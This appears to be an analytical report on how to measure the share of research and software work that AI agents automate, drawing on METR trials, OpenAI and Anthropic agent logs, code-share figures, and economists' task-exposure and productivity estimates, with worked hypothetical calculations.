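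Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median gain in speed of 3 times and a gain in the value of their work of 1.4 to 2 times. They also estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The respondents were not the developers in that trial, and value isn't the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason for caution about self-reported gains. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

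Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

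This design avoids two problems of the second trial, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody can withhold a task. Counting only active human time also helps when agents run in the background. But the result compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It also covers only one task, making a script faster, which the researchers chose. That task gives an agent a clear number to improve, and the gain on vaguer research could be quite different.

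### Five issues from METR's own code

Trials measure how long people take to finish tasks, which varies greatly from person to person. METR ran a small experiment on this for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), its paper on "time horizons." A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half of the time. METR took five recent issues from one of its private repositories and split one of them into two tasks. It recorded how long the code's maintainers had needed, then gave issues to outside contractors and to AI agents.

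The issues didn't need to have automatic tests. Maintainers graded each solution as they would a pull request, on a scale from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (can be merged unchanged).

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1, a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8, a change to a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
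| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 11, comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors were skilled professionals, but they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The description of issue 8 was little more than a note that a calculation did not reweight its data. That was enough for a maintainer, who knew what the calculation was for and where to find it. The contractor spent almost two hours on the issue, and the result still needed changes before anyone could merge it. All 15 attempts by the three models scored zero.

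The models knew the repository's tools and methods, which contractors often didn't, but they struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. They never completed issue 11 in about 30 attempts, though it involved writing simple comments and took a maintainer five minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, while the maintainers' times made the tasks look too easy. Like a contractor, a new model lacks the maintainers' background knowledge. But a company that wants to know how much labor AI would save needs the maintainers' times, because those are the hours it would otherwise pay for. On the two tasks it was good at, o1 would have saved the maintainers at most ten minutes, although the contractors spent 150 minutes on them.

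This also affects how to read time horizons. The paper gives o3, a leading model of early 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes, based mostly on people without prior knowledge of the task. If the same ratios between their times and maintainers' times held more widely, that would correspond to between 6 and 22 minutes of a maintainer's work. Newer models have far longer horizons, but these need the same conversion. The conversion factor is very uncertain, since only four of the six tasks have times for both groups and all of them come from one repository.

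Across the six tasks, o1's average score was 0.29, but only 0.03 when weighted by the maintainers' time, because it always failed one task that took up 81% of that time.

### Faster people and finished work

A trial measures how much faster a person finishes a job with AI. This is the net saving in the earlier formula, *s* × *b* − *x* − *v*, after subtracting the time that people spend instructing the AI (*x*) and checking its work (*v*). A replay has AI attempt the job without a person, and estimates *s*, the probability that AI succeeds.

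AI can complete many tasks and still slow developers down. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes by hand and AI succeeds 40% of the time. If instructing the AI and checking its result take 59 minutes, and the developer does the job by hand whenever the AI fails, the job takes 119 minutes on average, 19 minutes longer than without AI. METR's small study of hidden tests suggested that AI in early 2025 could do a good part of the work on some tasks, but it still slowed developers down in the trial.

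AI that never finishes a job alone can still save time by finding the right file or writing a first draft. METR's survey respondents reported working three times as fast in the spring of 2026. In Hong's tests that November, no current model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Even if the respondents were right, the two findings would not conflict.

A company cannot directly convert a speed-up into a share of tasks automated. If AI halves the total time for ten equal tasks, it may have finished five of them alone or done half of each. The average saving is the same in both cases, but in the second, every task still needs an engineer.

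A speed-up in coding also has to be combined with the rest of the job, which METR's trials excluded. In a note from July 2026, METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else. If coding took a share *β* of the time before AI and AI makes it *g* times as fast, total output rises by a factor of

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here *σ* measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. Suppose coding took half the time and is now three times as fast. Output rises by 50% if the two kinds of work can't replace each other at all (*σ* = 0), and doubles if they can replace each other fairly easily (*σ* = 2). METR doesn't know which value fits AI research, so it tries a range.

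Evidence from companies suggests that work other than writing code can limit output considerably. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms, comparing those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and the lines of code added by 30%. But the number of issues resolved did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. The study wasn't randomized, so early adopters may differ in other ways, but it includes the review work that METR's task-level trials left out.

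Trials and replays can each cover some of what the other misses. A company could ask its developers to record separately the tasks they refuse to do without AI, then run an agent on those tasks. A high success rate would support METR's view that the trial understated the benefit. Conversely, if an agent passes 80% of a set of tasks but developers who use it on similar tasks are no faster, either the grader is too lenient or instructing and checking the agent takes too long.

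Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same tasks. If researchers already know how long people took, adding a run by AI alone takes little extra work. If people with AI do better than AI alone, people are still contributing, but how they contribute depends on how they and the AI divide the work. A person who corrects the AI's mistakes is providing oversight, while one who does a separate part of the task may never look at the AI's work.

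## Logs of work that companies hand to AI agents

A company whose staff already use AI agents can measure the agents on the job instead of in a test. The company's logs record each task an employee gave an agent, what the agent did, and whether the employee stepped in. A reviewer, usually another AI model, reads the logs and decides which tasks succeeded.

Logs cover much of the work that a merge history leaves out, including unfinished tasks, rejected pull requests and work that never involved a code change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about agents in its research organization, describes a shift that a replay of merged changes would have missed. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions, apparently because agents now do much of this troubleshooting.

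Employees choose which tasks to hand to AI agents, and they mostly choose tasks they expect an agent to do well. In the formula for selection bias, *r* becomes the probability that someone delegates a given task. Employees' expectations rise with each new model, so the mix of tasks in the log changes along with the agents' ability.

### Agent workdays

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

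Running time measures only how long agents were busy, so a ratio of 3.1 to 1 doesn't mean that agents do 76% of the work. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds all eight hours to the total, while one that finishes a person's full day of work in ten minutes adds only ten minutes.

OpenAI's staff seem to value agents less than the agents' running time would suggest. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Measured by running time in October, agents would make up 85% of the team.

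### Which delegated tasks count

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The company grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across these groups.

The rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If the classifier reaches a verdict on 70 of 100 tasks and counts 35 as successes, the reported rate is 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from 35%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 65%, if they all succeeded. The uncertain tasks are probably not a random sample, because a log often shows whether a program ran but less often whether an analysis drew the right conclusion. Excluding them therefore probably favors work with a ready-made check, as the filters in a replay do.

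These data count a task as a success even if a person helped the agent. Somebody intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 40% of all tasks of this length, they completed fewer than 20% without help. An intervention could be a quick correction or an hour spent redesigning the experiment, so the number of interventions doesn't show how much human time a task still needed.

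### From 23% to 46%

OpenAI's second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents finish a delegated task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which serves a finished model to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*).

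The 46% is a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers delegated, so converting it to a share of all work requires knowing how much they delegated. Suppose a group has 1,000 hours of work and delegates 400, and agents complete 46% of those. Agents have then done 184 hours, or 18% of the total. If the group had delegated only 100 hours, the same success rate would mean 4.6%. AI might be able to do more than either figure, because agents might also have completed some of the work that people kept. In the 400-hour case, the share that AI could do might be anywhere from 18%, if agents could do none of the work people kept, to 78%, if they could do all of it.

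OpenAI's task mix also changed between March and October, which makes the doubling hard to interpret. Suppose researchers delegate only inference code and run monitoring, and agents succeed at 25% of the code tasks and 79% of the monitoring tasks throughout. If monitoring grows from 10% of delegated tasks to 50%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52% even though the agents have not improved. A similar shift may account for part of the real increase, since OpenAI reported in September that monitoring was among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January.

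The mix can also shift the other way, when staff respond to better models by delegating harder work. In another hypothetical case, staff delegate 100 hours of easy work, and agents complete 90% of it. A year later, staff delegate the same easy work plus 300 hours of harder work, and agents complete 95% of the easy work and 60% of the harder work. The success rate has dropped from 90% to 69%, although the amount of work agents complete has about tripled, from 90 hours to 275.

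*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* gives evidence that employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handed more complex tasks to its coding agent, Claude Code, over time. The 2025 study drew on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews, and 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. According to a summary of the study, average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale over about six months. The number of consecutive actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Because the tasks became more complex, a flat success rate over those months would have hidden real progress.

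### Why people delegate work that usually fails

The earlier formula for the time saved, *s* × *b* − *x* − *v*, suggests why researchers keep assigning inference coding tasks to agents even if the agents fail at three quarters of them. If a coding task takes ten hours by hand, the agent succeeds 25% of the time, and writing the request and checking the result take half an hour each, delegating the task saves 1.5 hours on average. By contrast, an agent might succeed at 95% of some fifteen-minute chores, but if writing the request and checking the result take ten minutes each, doing the chore by hand is quicker.

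People who delegate sensibly look for savings, which depend only partly on the chance of success. A log can therefore contain many tasks the agent was unlikely to complete and leave out easy chores. In interviews, Anthropic's employees said they often gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. Easy checking lowers *v*, and low stakes make a failure less harmful. Boredom affects which tasks enter the log, even though it is unrelated to the agent's ability. According to another summary of the study, engineers would not have enjoyed doing 44% of the work they did with Claude.

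The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per problem. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same problem and uses the one good result, the success rate is 25% per attempt but 100% per problem.

Some kinds of work hardly appear in the logs. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of research work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That could mean agents plan badly, researchers prefer to do the planning themselves, or planning takes few words. The logs don't show which explanation is right, which matters a great deal when estimating the share of work that is automated.

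### Four fifths of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 80% figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because the attribution system has gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person typed. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

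Even if measured perfectly, the share of code lines that AI writes would not measure the share of engineers' work it has taken over. If a company's engineers write as much code as before and an agent adds four lines for each of theirs, AI writes 80% of the code but has taken over none of the work the engineers used to do.

Suppose instead that the agent replaces engineers' typing. An engineer used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week on coding, and the agent takes over 80% of that, or 12.8 hours. If the engineer spends six hours instructing the agent and reading its code, the saving is 6.8 hours, or 17% of the week. The agent's share of lines is again 80%. Anthropic has run into this limit, as human code review has become a new bottleneck there.

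Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's model of coding and other work can be used to estimate roughly how much the value of the extra code matters. When σ = 1 in that model, researchers spend the same share of their time coding as before, and output rises by a factor of g^β. If coding took half their time (β = 0.5) and eight times as much code were eight times as useful (g = 8), output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new total were padding or code of no value, the factor would be √4, or 2. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, includes the guess that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

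The Rundown AI reports that METR separately tried to measure how AI assistance affected Anthropic's results. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and computing power also affects the pace. But if AI had taken over 80% of the work and people had spent all the freed time on more of the same work, output would have risen fivefold.

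### Sessions, next steps and work that Claude led

Anthropic also reports how often Claude succeeds in employees' coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded without corrections. That standard is stricter than OpenAI's in September, which allowed interventions, but the 76% covers only problems that someone chose to give to Claude.

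Anthropic also used these logs to test the research judgment of Claude models. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, as better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

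Anthropic warns that this is not a fair comparison with human judgment, because it deliberately chose moments when people could have done better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If one in ten moments resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the models' suggestions would be better about 24% of the time overall.

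Anthropic came closer to measuring an automation share in September 2026, with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main result, which is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August. The figure had been below 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude.

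The measured share of work that AI leads depends on whether tasks are weighted by the hours they used to take or the hours people spend on them now. Suppose one kind of task used to take 50 of a team's 100 weekly hours, and Claude now leads it while people spend five hours a week supervising. Claude leads 50% of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but 9% (5 of 55 hours) if they are weighted by the hours people now spend on the same jobs. An index built on current hours would give tasks less and less weight as AI took them over.

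| Company and month (2026) | Figure | Share of what | What earns no credit or stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October | 46% | Delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours | Work that researchers kept for themselves |
| OpenAI, October | 79% | Delegated checks on training runs | Every other kind of work |
| Anthropic, May | Over 80% | Lines of code merged to production | Work without code, and code that nobody merged |
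| Anthropic, May | 76% | Coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks | Problems that nobody gave to Claude |
| Anthropic, August | 26% | AI research and development, weighted by human time | Tasks on which Claude helped but did not lead |

Claude's 80% share of Anthropic's merged code was more than three times the share of work that Claude led, although the merged-code figure is three months older. By Anthropic's later measure, treating the 80% as the share of work automated would overstate automation considerably.

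These problems also affect data from outside the AI companies. Anthropic classified about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people by the kind of work and whether it succeeded. The sample contains no information about the work these people do without Claude Code.

### Jobs that nobody would have done by hand

AI also does work that would not otherwise be done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work, and Anthropic says it would not have happened without Claude.

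The automation share defined at the start averages over hours that engineers worked, so it gives those fixes no weight, but a merge history may include hundreds of them. At a company that merges 6,000 changes a year, 800 extra fixes would make up about 12% of the new total, and a replay of that year would contain many tasks that no engineer would have attempted.

In Anthropic's staff study, respondents said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. They answered by picking one of five bands, such as 0–20% or 20–40%, according to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints, the true average of people's estimates could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. Staff used Claude in about 60% of their work at the time, so new work made up roughly 16% of the total. Some of it was minor repairs, labeled "papercuts" in the study, which accounted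 for 8.6% of tasks.

The survey also separates using AI from handing work over to it. Most respondents said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work, although they used Claude in 60% of it. Both figures have probably risen, since the models of 2025 were much weaker than today's, but a company still has to decide whether by automation it means using AI or fully delegating work to it.

Epoch AI looked for the effect of AI in the public merge history of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. For each merged pull request, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would have needed to make the same change without AI, and Epoch took the median. It then added up the hours for 41 core contributors by day. A "contributor-day" is a day on which one of them worked on a change that was later merged.

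| Quarter | Contributor-days | Worth at least 12 hours by hand | Worth at least 24 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, output on 8.2% of contributor-days exceeded what a person could do by hand in 24 hours of nonstop work. The starting figure of 2.0% represents only two days, but the rise since late 2025 is clear.

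The size of the rise depends on how well the models estimate hours. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were double the estimates, the days now in the 12-hour column would belong in the 24-hour one, and the share would have grown from 14.9% to 25.1% instead of from 2.0% to 8.2%. Such disagreement between estimates is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's task groups, because a range of two to four hours spans only a factor of two, and a different judge could easily have put many of the same tasks in another group.

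Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI "would build less, or build differently". If AI lets an engineer build something in an afternoon that would have taken 30 hours by hand, the engineer has saved 30 hours only if the thing was worth 30 hours of work.

### Old samples and recent ones

Once a company adopts agents, its merge history changes, which affects any later replay. Suppose that engineers merged 1,000 hours of work in 2024, 600 routine and 400 hard. By 2026 the company has the same needs, plus 500 hours of small jobs that became worthwhile only with AI. All hours are the time a person would need without AI. Staff give every job to the current model first, and people do whatever it fails at. The current model succeeds at 90% of the routine work, 30% of the hard work and 95% of the small jobs. A newer model succeeds at 95%, 50% and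 95%, and it succeeds wherever the current one does.

| What the company replays | Work in the sample | Current model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged in 2024 | 600 hours routine, 400 hard | 66% | 77% |
| All changes merged in 2026 | 600 hours routine, 400 hard, 500 of small jobs | 76% | 83% |
| Changes by people in 2026, without the small jobs | 60 hours routine, 280 hard | Near 0% | 32% |

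The sample from 2024 shows how much of the work engineers did before agents arrived AI could now do. The sample stays the same from year to year, so differences in scores come from the models, provided they haven't memorized the answers. But fewer and fewer engineers still have the job it describes.

A replay of everything merged in 2026 shows how well agents handle the work the company now produces. The current model scores 10 points higher on this replay than on the old sample, entirely because of the small jobs. A company that updated its sample every year could mistake the higher score for progress. Meta's Harvest benchmark faces this risk because its builders must keep replacing old changes that they can no longer undo.

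The changes that people still made in 2026 are mostly work at which the current model had failed. Its near-zero score on them would look alarming next to the 66%, but both scores come from the same model. This sample is useful for finding out what work a new model could take over from people, and the newer model's 32% would mean that it could do some of the work engineers have still been doing. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of people's effort in its own research.

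A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. This is too strong a claim about a fixed sample, which has a definite meaning if readers know what year it comes from. The objection is much stronger against a recent sample that mixes old and new kinds of work. A company could separate the two kinds by asking engineers, when they merge a change, whether they would have made it without AI. Their answers would be rough, but the company couldn't recover this information from the code two years later.

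## Economists' estimates of which tasks AI can affect

Economists usually start from descriptions of whole jobs rather than a company's logs and merge history, which record only some of its work. In the task approach, they treat an occupation as a list of tasks, rate how far AI could do or speed up each one, and average the ratings to get the occupation's exposure. Raters can score every task on the list, including planning and customer calls that never reach a code repository, but they do so without observing AI attempt any of them.

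### The list behind the estimates

Most US estimates rely on O\*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. One task, for people who handle money in casinos, is to "cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons." O\*NET also has 2,087 broader activities, many of which several occupations share.

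Exposure estimates and replays both score a list of past work, but their largest errors have different sources. A replay runs a real agent on a small and unusual part of the work, so the main concern is selection, Cov(r, s) / E[r] in the earlier formula. An exposure estimate covers almost everything on its list, so *r* is close to 1 and selection within the list is unimportant. The main concern is instead the grading term, E[r(g − s)] / E[r], because the grade *g* is somebody's guess after reading one sentence about the task.

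The list of tasks can still introduce selection bias. Eloundou and colleagues worry that dividing jobs into tasks may systematically omit skills that people need but seldom spell out. They also note that some tasks depend on others. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the lists don't represent how people work.

### Rating jobs or rating tasks

The best-known disagreement in this field predates today's language models. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn later put the figure at 9%.

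Frey and Osborne labeled some occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a classifier to estimate the probability of automation for the others. They counted everyone in an occupation as at high risk if its probability was above 70%. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, so two bookkeepers could get different results if one only entered figures and the other also advised clients.

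A hypothetical example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose 20 of 100 bookkeepers mostly enter figures and have a 90% risk of automation, while the other 80 also advise clients and have a risk of 67.5%. The average risk is 72%. Two economists who agree about what machines can do could still report different totals. One who applies the average to the whole occupation would report 100 jobs at high risk, while one who rates each worker would report 20.

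Estimates for language models are just as sensitive to the threshold. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) finds that AI could do all of the work in only about 1% of US jobs, and between 90% and 99% of the work in more than a quarter of US jobs. If a job counts as exposed when AI could do at least half of the work, 42% of jobs are exposed.

Rating too broad a unit is also a problem, because a single rating can't be right for every job the unit covers. Eloundou and colleagues point out that O\*NET's activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to a casino cashier, who deals with people in person, and to an online merchant, who needs only a computer.

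### The exposure formulas

For *GPTs are GPTs*, people and an early version of GPT-4 sorted tasks using this rubric:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | A language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality |
| E1, direct exposure | A language model in a chat window could cut the time by at least half at the same quality |
| E2, exposure with extra software | The model alone could not do that, but software built on it could |

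The "same quality" condition means that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it partly because it was easy for raters to apply.

Let E1 and E2 now stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels. The paper defines three measures:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

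The measure α excludes tasks that need software nobody has built yet. The main measure, β, gives those tasks half credit, and ζ gives them full credit, as if the software existed. Tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" get twice the weight of those it marks as "supplemental".

Here is how that works for an invented software engineer:

| Task | Weight | Label | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and change code | 2 | E1 | 6 |
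| Investigate faults | 2 | E2 | 8 |
| Decide with managers what to build | 2 | E0 | 14 |
| Review colleagues' code | 2 | E2 | 4 |
| Write documentation | 1 | E1 | 2 |
| Train new staff | 1 | E0 | 6 |

The weights add up to 10, with 3 for tasks labeled E1 and 4 for tasks labeled E2, so α is 0.3, β is 0.5 and ζ is 0.7. Weighting by hours instead gives an α of 0.2, a β of 0.35 and a ζ of 0.5, because this engineer spends a lot of time deciding what to build. Pass rates that count every merged change equally also ignore how long the work took. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring each task's importance produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, though using O\*NET's importance scores didn't change their findings much.

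These numbers measure the share of the engineer's work that AI could speed up, not the share it could take over. Weighted by hours, ζ includes 20 of the 40 hours, because AI and suitable software could at least halve the time those tasks take. That would save at least 10 hours a week, or 25%, but the engineer might still have to take part in every task. The paper defines exposure without separating AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them, and it says that technical feasibility doesn't guarantee automation or higher productivity.

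Across occupations, the human raters' scores averaged 0.14 for α, 0.30 for β and 0.46 for ζ. The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed ranged from 3% to 49%, depending on how much extra software the measure assumed.

### How well the raters agreed

| Measure | Same rating from people and GPT-4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| α | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| β | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| ζ | 82.1% | 0.65 |

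The 80.8% agreement on α is only slightly better than chance. People and GPT-4 each gave the E1 label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who assigned that few labels at random would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had labeled E1. For ζ, chance agreement would be about 50%, so 82.1% is well above chance. The raters largely agreed on whether AI could ever help with a task, but agreed little on which tasks a chat window alone could speed up.

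Agreement also can't show that a rating is correct. The researchers adjusted GPT-4's instructions to match a set of human labels, so its ratings aren't an independent check. The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew AI well, but most had never done the jobs they were rating.

### From exposed tasks to productivity

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts with exposure to estimate how much AI will raise productivity. The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving raises total productivity in proportion to the share of the economy it affects. For example, if AI cuts costs by 10% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, total productivity rises by about 0.5%.

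Acemoglu multiplies four numbers. About 19.9% of US output comes from exposed tasks. Using AI would be profitable in 23% of those, which leaves about 4.6% of output. In the tasks where companies do adopt AI, it saves 27% of labor costs, and labor accounts for 57% of the value of those tasks. The result is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

So the calculation starts with a fifth of the economy and ends with an estimate that productivity would be about 0.7% higher after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. A replay's pass rate can inform the first step at best, because it doesn't show whether a company would find it worthwhile to use AI on the work or how much money that would save.

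The replies to Acemoglu mostly keep the formula and change the numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, get nearly ten times the effect:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Arnon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 40% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 23%, rising later |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Gain in productivity | 0.7% over ten years | 6.8% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035 |

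The first two columns differ most in exposure, and that difference alone triples the result. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. The 23% for profitability comes from a study of computer vision at its current cost. Aghion and Bunel argue that if computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, that share would reach about 50% within a decade.

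The estimates of labor savings differ because they use different experiments. Acemoglu averaged two, on professional writing and customer service. He left out a third, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because its task was too narrow. That task was the same basic web server that Becker and colleagues contrasted with METR's own trial. Aghion and Bunel included this experiment, a choice that affects their forecast for the whole economy, and also used a later, higher figure for customer service.

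Arnon uses the same ratings of the same tasks as Acemoglu but interprets them differently. Besides E0 to E2, Eloundou and colleagues had a separate automation scale with five levels for how much of a task AI could complete: none, under 50%, 50–90%, 90–99% and all of it. For convenience, they scored these levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so tasks of which AI could do 50–90% were treated as ones of which it could do exactly half, and they fell short of the threshold for exposure. Arnon includes these tasks at 70%, the middle of their range, and gets 40% where Acemoglu got 20%. Adding the tasks of which AI could do less than half, at a weight of 0.25, would raise Arnon's figure to 48%.

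*Miracle or Myth?*, a study published by the OECD, also accounts for how fast companies adopt AI and how industries supply each other. Its main estimates range from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel warn that calculations of this kind leave out AI's effect on the production of new ideas. That is a large omission for anyone interested in AI research, because the work of research is producing ideas.

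### Conversations in place of ratings

Anthropic estimated time savings from 100,000 conversations with Claude in 2025 rather than from experiments. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the person took with it. The median estimated saving was more than 80%. Anthropic matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks, weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by the occupation's share of wages, and counted no saving for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. By these estimates, if everyone adopted the AI of that time within ten years, total productivity would grow by an extra 1.1% a year, about 15 times Acemoglu's figure.

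The calculation has a selection problem much like a replay's. It assumes that the conversations represent all instances of a task, but people choose what to bring to Claude. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours a week writing code and takes the three most suitable hours of it to Claude, which saves 80% of that time. The real saving is 2.4 hours, but applying 80% to the whole task gives 8 hours. The estimates also can't account for the time people spend checking and fixing Claude's work after a conversation ends, and Anthropic says this probably makes them too high.

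The time weights are uncertain too, because Claude also estimated them. It estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and another 15% analyzing and rewriting programs. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft developers reported spending about 11% of their week coding. The categories differ, and the survey figure is probably a median, but a model's time weights still need checking against records of what people do.

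Anthropic tested how well Claude estimates the time work takes, using 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers, which is surprisingly close given that Claude saw only a title and description. But Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. An automation share weighted by such estimates would give long tasks too little weight, as counting every task equally also does.

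### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which covers tasks that AI could in theory speed up and that people actually use Claude for at work. A task counts as covered once there is enough work-related use of Claude for it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use where a person works with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages these scores across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time spent on each.

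Three measures that all build on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings give very different pictures of computer and mathematical jobs:

| What the measure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could speed up, from Anthropic's report | 94% |
| Work that AI could do, from Arnon | 62.6% |
| Tasks that people use Claude for at work, from Anthropic's report | 33% |

A task may be missing from real use because models can't do it, or because of law, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that AI could speed it up but has never seen Claude do it. Still, 97% of observed use is on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as at least partly exposed.

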